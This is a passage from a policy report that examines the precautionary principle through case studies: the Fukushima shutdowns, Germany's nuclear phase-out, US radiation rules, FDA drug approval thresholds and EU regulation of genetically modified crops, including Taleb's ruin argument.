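Neidell and colleagues conclude that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did. This claim was in the abstract of an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), but is only in the main text of the final version. It depends on extrapolating beyond the 21 cities, because the 1,280 deaths there are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation together. Smaller towns may have different climates, houses and heating.

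The shutdowns also did not cause all of the price rise. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel in 2012, mainly because of unrest in the Middle East. Prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had never had nuclear power. The economists allow for nationwide changes when they estimate how prices affect deaths, but their total appears to include deaths from the whole price rise, part of which would have happened without the shutdowns. But they do not count deaths from the air pollution that the extra coal, oil and gas produced.

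Japan closed its other reactors after the accident, so the closures could help only by preventing later ones. If each of those had killed as many people as Fukushima, the closures would have had to prevent more than three of them in four years to make up for 4,500 deaths. If an accident might have killed 50,000 people, a 9% chance of preventing one would have been enough. Both conditions look hard to meet, since Japan had seen one major accident in about 45 years of nuclear power, and it killed far fewer than 50,000. But this comparison counts only deaths, and people also lose their homes and land in an accident.

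The government could have let the reactors least exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis keep running while their owners improved them, and closed only the rest. The evacuation was also a precaution, and its 1,232 deaths outnumber the projected deaths from radiation by more than nine to one. This does not show that the evacuation was a mistake, since people who stayed would have received higher doses, but it suggests that officials should have planned for the risks of moving frail people in a hurry.

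### Germany's return to coal

Germany took eight of its 17 reactors offline almost immediately after Fukushima and never restarted them. It had closed two more by the end of 2017. Nothing had changed in the reactors, so any change in the power system that followed is less likely to have caused the closures. This makes the closures useful to economists studying their effects.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used a machine-learning model to predict how much electricity each German power plant would have produced, hour by hour, if the reactors had stayed open. The model drew on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and each plant's features. They compared this with a prediction that included the closures and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then estimated how the extra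 fuel burned affected air pollution near each plant and how many people that pollution would kill.

That working paper put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. News stories about an earlier draft, such as the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, popularised the death figure. In the final version (2022), Jarvis and colleagues give a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

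A rough calculation supports them. If an accident would cost €500 billion, closing ten reactors pays only if it prevents one accident every 60 to 170 years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 750 years. The closures would break even only if the German reactors were at least four times as dangerous as the average, or if an accident cost at least four times the assumed €500 billion. Germany also avoided some nuclear waste, but the economists found that even the largest estimates of the combined savings from avoiding waste and accidents fell far short of their original $12 billion.

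The study has weaknesses. The economists had hourly output data for individual plants only for 2015 to 2017, after most of the closures, so they had to use a model to infer how plants would have run in a system with far more nuclear power. Most of the cost is deaths converted into money, so the total also depends heavily on the value they gave to a life.

Germany could also have kept the nuclear phase-out and burned less coal. *Nuclear phase-out*, a 2025 review of earlier simulations, describes one in which running the reactors until 2038 avoided 45 to 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The order in which a country closes its plants also affects health, because coal pollution kills people every year and a reactor does serious harm only if something goes badly wrong.

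### American reform in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, aiming to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He told the agency to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions are necessary.

The agency's July 2026 proposal would keep the linear model, because officials found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and no better model ready for use, but it would abolish ALARA. Instead, companies would have to take specified precautions at set dose levels below the legal limits, with more demanding ones as a worker's dose approached the limit. The annual limits would stay at 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, but companies could let some workers exceed the annual limit if their total over several years stayed low enough, and could apply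 for higher public limits in particular cases.

This compromise may have legal as well as scientific reasons. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) notes that the NRC had reaffirmed the model in 2021 and that little new evidence had appeared since. A court might have asked why the agency had changed its position.

The proposal makes sense as a way to give companies a stopping point, but it fits less well with the linear model, since a company could ignore cheap ways of reducing a dose once it had taken the specified precautions. NRC officials say that companies may keep their current practices, and most existing plants probably will. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA. The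 NRC took comments until 31 August 2026, and its rule could take effect early in 2027.

Other changes concern accidents rather than everyday doses. In October 2026 the NRC issued *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, a rule that lets companies reuse evidence from civilian and military demonstration reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, opponents fear that this could bypass independent civilian oversight, while the NRC says it will still review every application itself. It will have fewer experienced staff for those reviews. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

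In November the NRC set deadlines for disputes over licences. The most complex cases will usually follow an 18-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Two weeks later the agency limited the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will no longer regularly review the agency's safety research or have the right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill on the committee's role, according to Keith's *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances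 Fuel Measures* (2026).

The committee's chairman supports the change, and the NRC can still ask for extra reviews. But the lost powers matter for preventing mistakes like Japan's, because a committee that can raise a subject unasked is more likely to force officials to face an unwelcome estimate. The NRC expects to save about $390,000 a year, which is very little compared with the value of even a small reduction in the chance of a meltdown.

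### Whether one bias explains both errors

The availability heuristic would predict neglect before an accident and overreaction after it. Germany fits this pattern best. Angela Merkel's government had extended the life of the newer reactors into the 2030s, but it reversed that decision within three months of Fukushima, after an estimated 250,000 people protested.

Even in Germany, the Fukushima accident changed the timetable more than the policy. An earlier government had already agreed around 2000 to close every reactor by about 2022, and Merkel returned to a version of that plan. In 2015, four years after the accident, more than 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out. Support based on memories of the accident would have fallen as those memories faded, so a lasting dread of radiation, or different values, may explain it better.

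Availability explains the other cases less well. TEPCO's managers had a tsunami calculation in front of them, a financial reason to doubt it, and a regulator unlikely to press them, which is closer to Steel's account of how interested parties delay precautions. The American dose rule lasted through decades without a major accident at home, so it was not a brief overreaction. A government can also make both errors at once, by spending too much on reducing small everyday doses and too little on guarding against rare disasters.

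The effect of a fixed default would have depended on what it covered. If Japanese law had required operators to prepare for the highest credible tsunami estimate until someone refuted it, TEPCO would have had to protect its generators from 2008 while the engineers studied the method. The law would also have had to require operators to report such estimates at once, because a regulator cannot apply a default to dangers it does not know about. The cost would have been modest even if the estimate had proved wrong.

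After the Fukushima accident, a default that no reactor may run until its owner proves it safe would have led to much the same shutdowns that Japan and Germany chose, with similar deaths from cold and pollution. The United States already had a default for everyday radiation, but it mainly failed by giving companies no clear point at which they could stop reducing doses. More caution in general would have helped before Fukushima but done harm in the other two cases. Less caution in general would have helped in those two cases but weakened protection against accidents. The American reforms of 2026 raise this problem because they relax both the control of small doses and the independent review of accident risks.

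## Medicines: approval before sale

An American company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Economists have measured the effects of this precautionary default better than those of any other. The officials who apply it probably lean towards caution, unlike the regulators of offshore oil. Because trials have known error rates, researchers can estimate how strict the rule should be.

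### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The United States already had a weaker default. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked, and that practically nobody supervised tests on patients.

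Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she thought the tests were inadequate. But the law allowed companies to hand out experimental drugs, and 1,200 American doctors had received over 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten of the women among them had babies with deformities.

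Congress had been holding hearings since 1959 on high drug prices and exaggerated claims. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) doubts that the hearings would have led to a law without thalidomide. The 1962 law put trials under FDA supervision, ended the time limit on the agency's reviews, and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. That last requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective.

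Applications for new drugs grew much longer. One company, Parke-Davis, submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and more than 72,000 pages for another in 1968.

### Who gets the blame

President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for blocking thalidomide, an honor officials seldom get for approving a good drug quickly. Reporters can find the victims of a harmful drug, but hardly anyone blames the FDA when patients die waiting for a useful one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Officials therefore have a reason to ask for another study even when the delay will probably cause more deaths than it prevents.

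Requiring approval by default may itself strengthen this bias. Before 1962, a drug could reach the market if the FDA did nothing. Now an official must approve every new drug, so the public can trace any harm to that decision. Making an already strict regulator more cautious can do more harm than good, as in the earlier example of 100 technologies.

This argument describes an incentive but does not prove that officials act on it. Peltzman's data contain a hint from hospitals. A year after their introduction, new drugs from 1960 to 1962 made up 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories and 14% of sales outside hospitals. After four years the hospital share had doubled to 11.8%, close to the share outside, so hospitals had apparently been too hesitant at first. Peltzman suggests that they feared the publicity a mistake would bring, though their committees may just have been slow.

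The FDA also faces pressure to be less cautious. People with a fatal disease know who they are and can campaign for a drug, and Congress has repeatedly told the agency to be more flexible about serious illnesses. The bias towards caution is probably weaker for drugs that treat such illnesses than for drugs whose future users are not organised.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 law had harmed patients. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs mainly from the size of the market. Under this model, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had not changed, but they introduced about 16.

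Fewer drugs could still have been an improvement if most of the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs would have dropped once doctors had tried them. Demand barely changed over four years, so he concluded that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs. He put the benefits lost through reduced innovation at $300 million to $400 million a year, and the cost of weaker price competition at about $50 million. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the savings on ineffective drugs were much smaller than these losses. The net effect resembled a tax of 5% to 10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescriptions each year.

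According to Seidman, officials and others in the policy world received this estimate coldly. His account of the drug market also suggests a weakness in the estimate. Doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, since many patients recover anyway and others would have worsened on any treatment. Steady sales could therefore mean either that a drug worked or that doctors were still mistaken about it.

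Peltzman's own figures give some reason to doubt his view that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the law. He used the American Medical Association's drug guide to identify drugs that were unproven, or no better than a cheaper alternative. Of the drugs the guide assessed, 16 of the 80 from 1960–62 were in this group, as were 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. The annual number of these doubtful drugs fell by about 76%, and that of the others by about 43%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the FDA was screening out a larger share of bad drugs than of good ones, while still losing many good ones.

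Other causes may explain part of the decline. Peltzman cites a comparison by the pharmacologist William Wardell, in which America introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This supports the idea that the American law mattered. But if Wardell counted American drugs as Peltzman did, British introductions must also have fallen, by about a fifth. Peltzman attributes this to the American law too, because British firms also sold in America and its costs discouraged them as well.

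The estimate leaves out unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs, which matter most for an argument about catastrophe. Peltzman analysed them separately, weighing the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide against the harm from delaying major advances, and concluded that including these drugs made the law look worse. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative because nobody knows how many disasters or breakthroughs to expect.

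Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, describes another harm from requiring approval that analysts often miss. While patients wait for a drug to be approved, many turn to treatments outside the FDA's control that may be unsafe or useless, so the default does not keep them away from untested remedies.

### The best error rate for a trial

Peltzman's estimate covers the whole law. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, ask the narrower question of how convincing a trial should be before the FDA approves a drug.

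In a drug trial, a false positive means that a useless drug appears to work, which leads the FDA to approve it, whereas elsewhere in this report the term means restricting something safe. The usual limit on false positives in trials is 2.5%, so a useless drug has one chance in 40 of passing. This is half the familiar 5% threshold because it counts only chance results in the drug's favour. Lowering the limit protects patients from useless drugs but makes effective ones more likely to fail.

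The 2015 working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method in detail. It measures harm per patient on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which the economists put at 0.07 for every disease, using American data on harm from medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, so they measure that harm by the disease's severity:

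severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

Years lived with disability are weighted by how disabling the condition is, and all figures are for one year. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Prostate cancer kills many people, but far more live with it, and doctors can treat it.

The economists assume that half of the drugs work. They also count harm during the trial, since some patients take a useless drug, and each additional patient delays an effective one for everybody else. They then choose the trial size and the threshold that together minimise the expected harm. For a given trial size, the best false-positive rate is

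Φ(ln C ÷ d − d ÷ 2)

C is the harm from rejecting an effective drug divided by the harm from approving a useless one. d measures how well the trial can tell an effective drug from a useless one, and it grows with the number of patients. Φ uses the bell curve to convert the result into a probability. For pancreatic cancer, C is about 10 and d is about 2.8, which gives a probability of 28%.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-positive rate |
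|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The published version puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Patients with a deadly disease and no good treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails and a great deal by missing one that works. For milder diseases, the side effects of a useless drug are worse than going without an effective one, so the best threshold is stricter than the usual 2.5%.

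Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer in trials of the size shown, and 50 of the drugs work. With the usual threshold, the FDA would approve about one useless drug and reject nearly ten effective ones. With the looser threshold, it would approve 14 useless drugs and reject fewer than one effective drug. The usual threshold causes almost five times as much expected harm to patients as the looser one. For prostate cancer, the usual threshold causes only about a quarter more harm per patient than the best threshold.

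So how strict a default should be depends on the stakes on each side, as in the general inequality for defaults. Researchers can put numbers to this principle for medicines. Congress could keep requiring approval before sale and let the standard of proof vary with the disease.

These numbers are less certain than the principle because they depend on the assumed share of drugs that work. Montazerhodjat and Lo find that the best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer drugs rises from 27.9% to 51.2% if 60% of the drugs work instead of 50%. Their formulas give about 11% if 30% work and about 4% if 10% work. The case for a much looser threshold therefore needs a realistic estimate of how many drugs work, which the FDA could make from its own records.

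The model also leaves out the money people spend on useless drugs, and uses the same figure for side effects whether a drug is gentle or highly toxic. Mistakes like these could cancel the gains from a tailored threshold. *Error Costs When Testing at Multiple Alpha Levels* (2024) examines a simpler method that tests results at several thresholds without a model of costs. This method is not optimal, but it may do less harm on average than a threshold optimized with a faulty model.

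### From two trials to one

For decades the FDA interpreted the 1962 law as requiring at least two successful trials. A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials at the usual threshold. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial would be the default. According to BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026), companies would also have to supply supporting evidence, such as data on how the drug works or results from related drugs.

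Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had already been the most common number of studies behind an approval since 2017. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's former drug director, told The Independent (*FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals*, 2026) that dropping the requirement would mainly affect drugs for common diseases, because drugs for cancers and rare diseases were already being approved on a single trial.

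Isakov and colleagues' calculation partly supports the change. For diabetes, the best false-positive rate they calculate is about half the rate for one trial but some 20 times the rate for two, so requiring two trials looks too strict and requiring one looks a little too lax. The supporting evidence might make one trial strict enough if the FDA insists on good evidence. For pancreatic cancer, even one trial with a 2.5% false-positive rate is much stricter than the best standard they calculate.

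Under the new default, the FDA would also have to explain why it wanted a second study, whereas companies used to have to justify a single one, the consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace (*FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). Officials who fear blame may still ask for a second study. It is sometimes worth the cost, since Grossman has worked on drugs that did very well in a first study and worse in the next. Makary and Prasad estimate that a major trial costs $30 million to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*.

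It is unclear how long the policy will last. Makary and Prasad announced it in a medical journal without publishing a draft for comment, and both left the agency in the spring. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, backed away from policies announced this way. The Straits Times' *Sara Brenner to take over as acting US FDA commissioner* (2026) reports another change of leadership at the end of November.

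The FDA has also drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence about a drug. This could make it easier to use realistic odds. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a statistician's commentary, notes that the draft's first approach still bases a trial's design on its false-positive rate.

### Why catastrophes are harder to calculate

The harm from a bad drug is bounded. Thalidomide injured the children of women who took it, but the harm could not spread further. Analysts can therefore estimate a drug's total harm by multiplying the average harm per patient by the number of patients. For a technology that might kill millions, the size of the worst outcome is uncertain and can dominate the estimate.

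Researchers can also test a drug on a limited number of people, compare them with others who did not take it, and repeat the trial if the result is doubtful. From hundreds of earlier drugs, the FDA has a record of how often promising ones fail. Nobody can run a controlled trial of a global catastrophe, and an unprecedented technology has no such record. Without data from trials or past failures, the formula still shows which quantities matter but cannot provide a threshold.

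The FDA can withdraw a drug after approving it. Since 1992 it has approved some drugs early, based on indirect signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, and required a further trial afterwards. A mistaken approval may hurt patients in the meantime, but the FDA can reverse it. A regulator that cannot reverse its decision has a stronger reason to demand evidence first.

The officials' incentives may also differ. Drug regulators have seen what happens to colleagues who approve a harmful product. Officials who oversee a hazard that has never caused a disaster have no such example, so the FDA's caution is poor evidence that they will be cautious too.

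Approval rules for medicines can affect catastrophic risk because some medicines prevent catastrophes. Mulligan finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, improving health and changing the course of the economy. In a pandemic, a delay of a few months for additional testing could do far more harm than the side effects the testing was meant to detect.

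## Genetically modified crops in the European Union

In the European Union, nobody may grow or sell a genetically modified crop until the authorities have assessed its risks and approved it. This precautionary default dates from the early 1990s. Farmers elsewhere have grown such crops on a large scale for about 30 years without a catastrophe, yet European legislators did not relax the rule until 2026, and then only for some gene-edited plants.

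### Who assesses and who decides

The default applies because of how breeders made a plant, regardless of its traits. A genetically modified organism (GMO) is an organism whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not occur naturally. The classic method is transgenesis, which inserts a gene from a species the crop could not breed with, such as a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to insects. The company seeking approval supplies the evidence, and the European Food Safety Authority assesses it. Approved crops still need labels, monitoring and records that trace them through the food chain.

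Scientists only advise on whether to approve genetically modified crops. LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017) explains that the European Commission drafts a decision and national governments vote on it. They need a qualified majority, which is 55% of the states with at least 65% of the population. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the result is "no opinion", and after an appeal the Commission has to decide.

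### The halt in approvals

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GMOs. According to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*, the five governments wanted to restore public confidence and apply the precautionary principle, and six others also called for a stricter framework. Times Higher Education (2003) reported that 19 applications were waiting by March 2003, ten of them for cultivation. The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules in September 2003 and approved a modified maize in May 2004.

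The five governments had set an exit condition that no applicant could meet, so even a company with excellent data on its crop had to wait for legislators to pass a law.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that there was a moratorium, since nobody had formally adopted one. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay". It also ruled against bans that six countries had kept on crops the EU had already approved. InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006) summarises the panel's reasoning that there was enough evidence to assess the risks of these crops and that none of the bans was based on such an assessment.

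The ruling was narrower than supporters on either side sometimes suggest. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* notes that the panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, whether Europe's approval law was legal, or whether the precautionary principle was a general principle of law. The EU could keep its default as long as it processed the applications.

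### Approved for import, seldom for planting

After 2004 the Commission regularly approved modified crops as food and animal feed, but hardly any for cultivation. According to Greens/EFA's *GMO cultivation* (2017), as of January 2017 the EU had authorised no new modified crop for planting in almost 20 years, apart from a short-lived potato. An older insect-resistant maize, MON810, was grown mainly in Spain.

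Evidence mattered little in the final decision on another maize, Pioneer's 1507. The company applied for permission to grow it in 2001. By 2012 the Food Safety Authority had issued six favourable opinions, according to EUbusiness, and in 2013 a court ruling forced the Commission to send the application to ministers. When governments voted again in 2017, DW reports, more opposed the maize than supported it, but neither side had a qualified majority, so the result was again "no opinion". EU Monitor notes that in the years after the 2003 regulation took effect, governments never reached a qualified majority for or against any GMO. The Commission could have approved the maize alone, but it was reluctant to overrule most of the governments.

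Defenders of the European rule think the Commission was right to hesitate. In *GM maize for cultivation*, the Greens argued that it should not please a handful of countries by authorising crops that most had refused, especially as pollen crosses borders. Early modified crops mainly helped farmers to control weeds and insects, so shoppers faced a risk, however small, for little visible benefit. People can reasonably refuse such a risk without proving the crop dangerous, much as a patient can refuse a safe operation.

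Consent is a better argument for labels than for a ban. Labels let each shopper decide, whereas a ban takes that choice away from farmers who want to grow the crop and people willing to eat it. The best reply from defenders of a ban is that organic farmers cannot avoid pollen from a neighbour's modified crop. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban the cultivation of approved crops within their borders, which accommodates national majorities but does little for anyone who disagrees with them.

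### Gene editing and the 2018 judgment

Breeders can also change a plant's own genes without adding foreign DNA, a process called mutagenesis. For decades they did this by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. European law exempted these methods because of their long safety record. Newer tools such as CRISPR make specific changes at chosen places in a plant's DNA, and a French union of small farmers argued in court that plants made this way should not be exempt.

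The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the farmers' union. Its *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) gives two reasons why the risks of the new techniques might resemble those of transgenesis. Directly changing a plant's genes can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and the new techniques produce varieties far faster than the old ones. The judges concluded that exempting the new techniques would fail to respect the precautionary principle.

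Many scientists were dismayed. EU Law Analysis (2018) reports that the plant scientist Stefan Jansson photographed his gene-edited cabbage before and after the ruling, and remarked that the same plant had become a GMO overnight. The judges' point about speed has some merit, since more new varieties mean more chances of a mistake. But radiation causes many unplanned mutations at once, and plants bred with it stayed exempt because breeders had used it for so long. A new technique can hardly build a similar record in Europe while each plant needs an authorisation that may take more than a decade.

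### The law of 2026

In 2019 national governments asked the European Commission to study the problem. The Commission reported in 2021 that the GMO rules were unsuitable for many gene-edited plants, and proposed a new law in July 2023. Negotiators reached a deal on 4 December 2025, and national governments endorsed it on 19 December, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. The European Parliament approved the final text on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions. The law has been in force since 16 July 2026, but according to the Commission it will apply only from 17 July 2028, so gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until then.

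The law divides plants made with the new techniques into two categories and leaves transgenic crops where they were.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Transgenic crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Could arise naturally or by ordinary breeding | More complex, or with an excluded trait | Gene from a species the crop cannot breed with |
| What the developer must show | Equivalence to conventional plants | Safety, with more flexible data requirements | Safety |
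| Labels | Seeds only | Seeds and products | Seeds and products |
| National bans on growing | Not under GMO law | Allowed | Allowed |

An annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sets the test for category 1. A developer may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, at each place, and may delete any number. No stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may have more than three of these changes. The developer may make longer insertions if the DNA comes from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop and does not disrupt a gene in a new way. The total may not exceed 20 changes per copy of the genome, so the limit is 120 for bread wheat, which has six copies, and 40 for barley, which has two. Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot qualify.

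The developer still bears the burden of proof, but showing that a plant meets the limits is much easier than showing that it is safe. A laboratory can check the limits before anyone sows the plant, whereas a safety assessment involves predicting its effects on people and nature. The limits are somewhat arbitrary, because an insertion of 21 nucleotides is no more dangerous than one of 20. Legislators based them on the changes found in nature and in conventional breeding, without evidence that harm begins at any particular number.

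Some critics think the rules are too strict, while others think they are too lax. Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026) argues that transgenic crops should also be treated like conventional ones, because neither kind of engineering creates new risks. Legislators answer that foreign genes might carry specific risks. According to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026), organic farmers' groups complain that shoppers will be unable to recognise category 1 food and that patents could give a few companies control over seeds. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that there is still no route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. Legislators left them out because scientists know less about them.

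### The ruin argument

Most of the European debate concerned ordinary harms such as allergies, resistant weeds and damage to insects. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make a more radical case in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that the danger is ruin, a loss from which a system cannot recover, as when a gambler loses everything or a species dies out.

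If each exposure to a risk has a probability p of causing ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin after n of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in 10,000, a figure Taleb and colleagues use as an illustration, the chance grows as follows.

| Exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A society that keeps accepting risks of ruin because each one looks reasonable by itself is almost certain to be ruined eventually. Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it is permanent. Any nonzero probability of ruin then outweighs any finite benefit, and cost-benefit analysis no longer applies.

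They would restrict this reasoning to harm that can spread through a whole system. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because even a meltdown does mostly local damage. They include modified crops because the crops can cross with wild plants and nobody can then recall the genes, because farmers plant the same variety over huge areas, and because almost everyone eats the products. They argue that in traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it can spread.

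The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each new crop has some chance of causing ruin, which is the point most in dispute. Taleb and colleagues describe how genes might escape, but not how an escaped gene could cause a worldwide collapse. They consider this unnecessary because they think analysts can judge whether harm could spread by looking at how connected a system is. But a gene usually spreads among wild plants only if it helps them. Tolerance to a herbicide is of little use where nobody sprays it, and maize barely survives without farmers. If there is no route to ruin, p is zero however many crops farmers plant.

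The exposures may not be independent either. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that modified crops can cause ruin at all. Then even 50,000 new crops carry a total risk of at most one in 10,000, because they all depend on the same unknown fact. Or suppose regulators learn from experience, so that each crop's risk starts at one in 10,000 and falls by 1% with each new crop. The total would never exceed about 1%, which is still an alarming chance of ruin but far from certainty.

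Treating ruin as infinitely bad is also a problem because going without a technology might lead to ruin too. If there is any chance that a new plant disease could cause a global famine that modified crops would prevent, both choices have infinite expected harm, and the method gives no basis for choosing between them. Taleb and colleagues call the appeal to famine a "deceitful strategy" and blame hunger on bad policies, such as turning American maize into fuel. They may be right about present hunger, but crops could still fail in the future.

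### Safety reviews and the cost of delay

For *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies examined about 900 publications and compared health trends in North America, where people had eaten genetically modified food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten little of it. They found no evidence that the food was less safe than conventional food, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had damaged the environment, though they warned that long-term environmental changes are hard to assess. The European Commission had reached a similar view in 2010 after funding 130 research projects over 25 years.

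Taleb and colleagues would reply that a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters, which is a fair statistical point. It would take about 30,000 introductions without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance of ruin is below one in 10,000 per crop. The reviews are strong evidence against common harms such as poisoning, but ruling out ruin also requires reasoning from biology.

Estimates of the cost of Europe's caution are less solid. PolicyArchive puts American growers' lost maize exports during the moratorium at about $300 million a year. But some of that money presumably went to other farmers, so the cost to the world was smaller.

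The most famous estimate concerns Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay.

That calculation treats the rice as available from the early 2000s. The first version, announced in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and one with much more came only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that opponents were not the main cause of the delay, because breeders then struggled to produce varieties that yielded enough for farmers to want them. Taleb and colleagues add that governments could have supplied vitamin A in other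 ways. European law had at most an indirect influence, since Asian governments made the decisions. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. The delay probably caused deaths, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many, or for Europe's share of the blame.

### Why the default was so hard to end

Toxicologists reduce their safety factor of 100 when a company supplies the right measurements. European GMO law had no equivalent for a whole class of crops. Companies had to produce evidence about each plant, but no text specified how much evidence would show that a technique no longer needed special rules. The ruin argument would make it even harder to exempt a technique from those rules, because Taleb and colleagues demand near-certainty of safety and a very long history without harm.

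After the 2018 judgment, only legislators could relax the rule for gene-edited plants, and they needed a qualified majority. Governments representing little more than a third of the population could therefore keep the default in place, whatever the evidence. The same voting rule had produced the deadlock over individual crops. For two decades the industry lost to governments whose voters distrusted its products, although Steel expects precaution to lose when a powerful industry stands to gain and the harm is uncertain.

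Safety evidence was only part of why the law finally changed. Another reason, according to the European Parliament and Council, is that laboratories often cannot distinguish a gene-edited plant from one with the same mutation produced by nature or ordinary breeding. An importer could therefore break the old rule without anyone being able to prove it. Legislators also hoped the new plants would help farmers cope with drought and disease.

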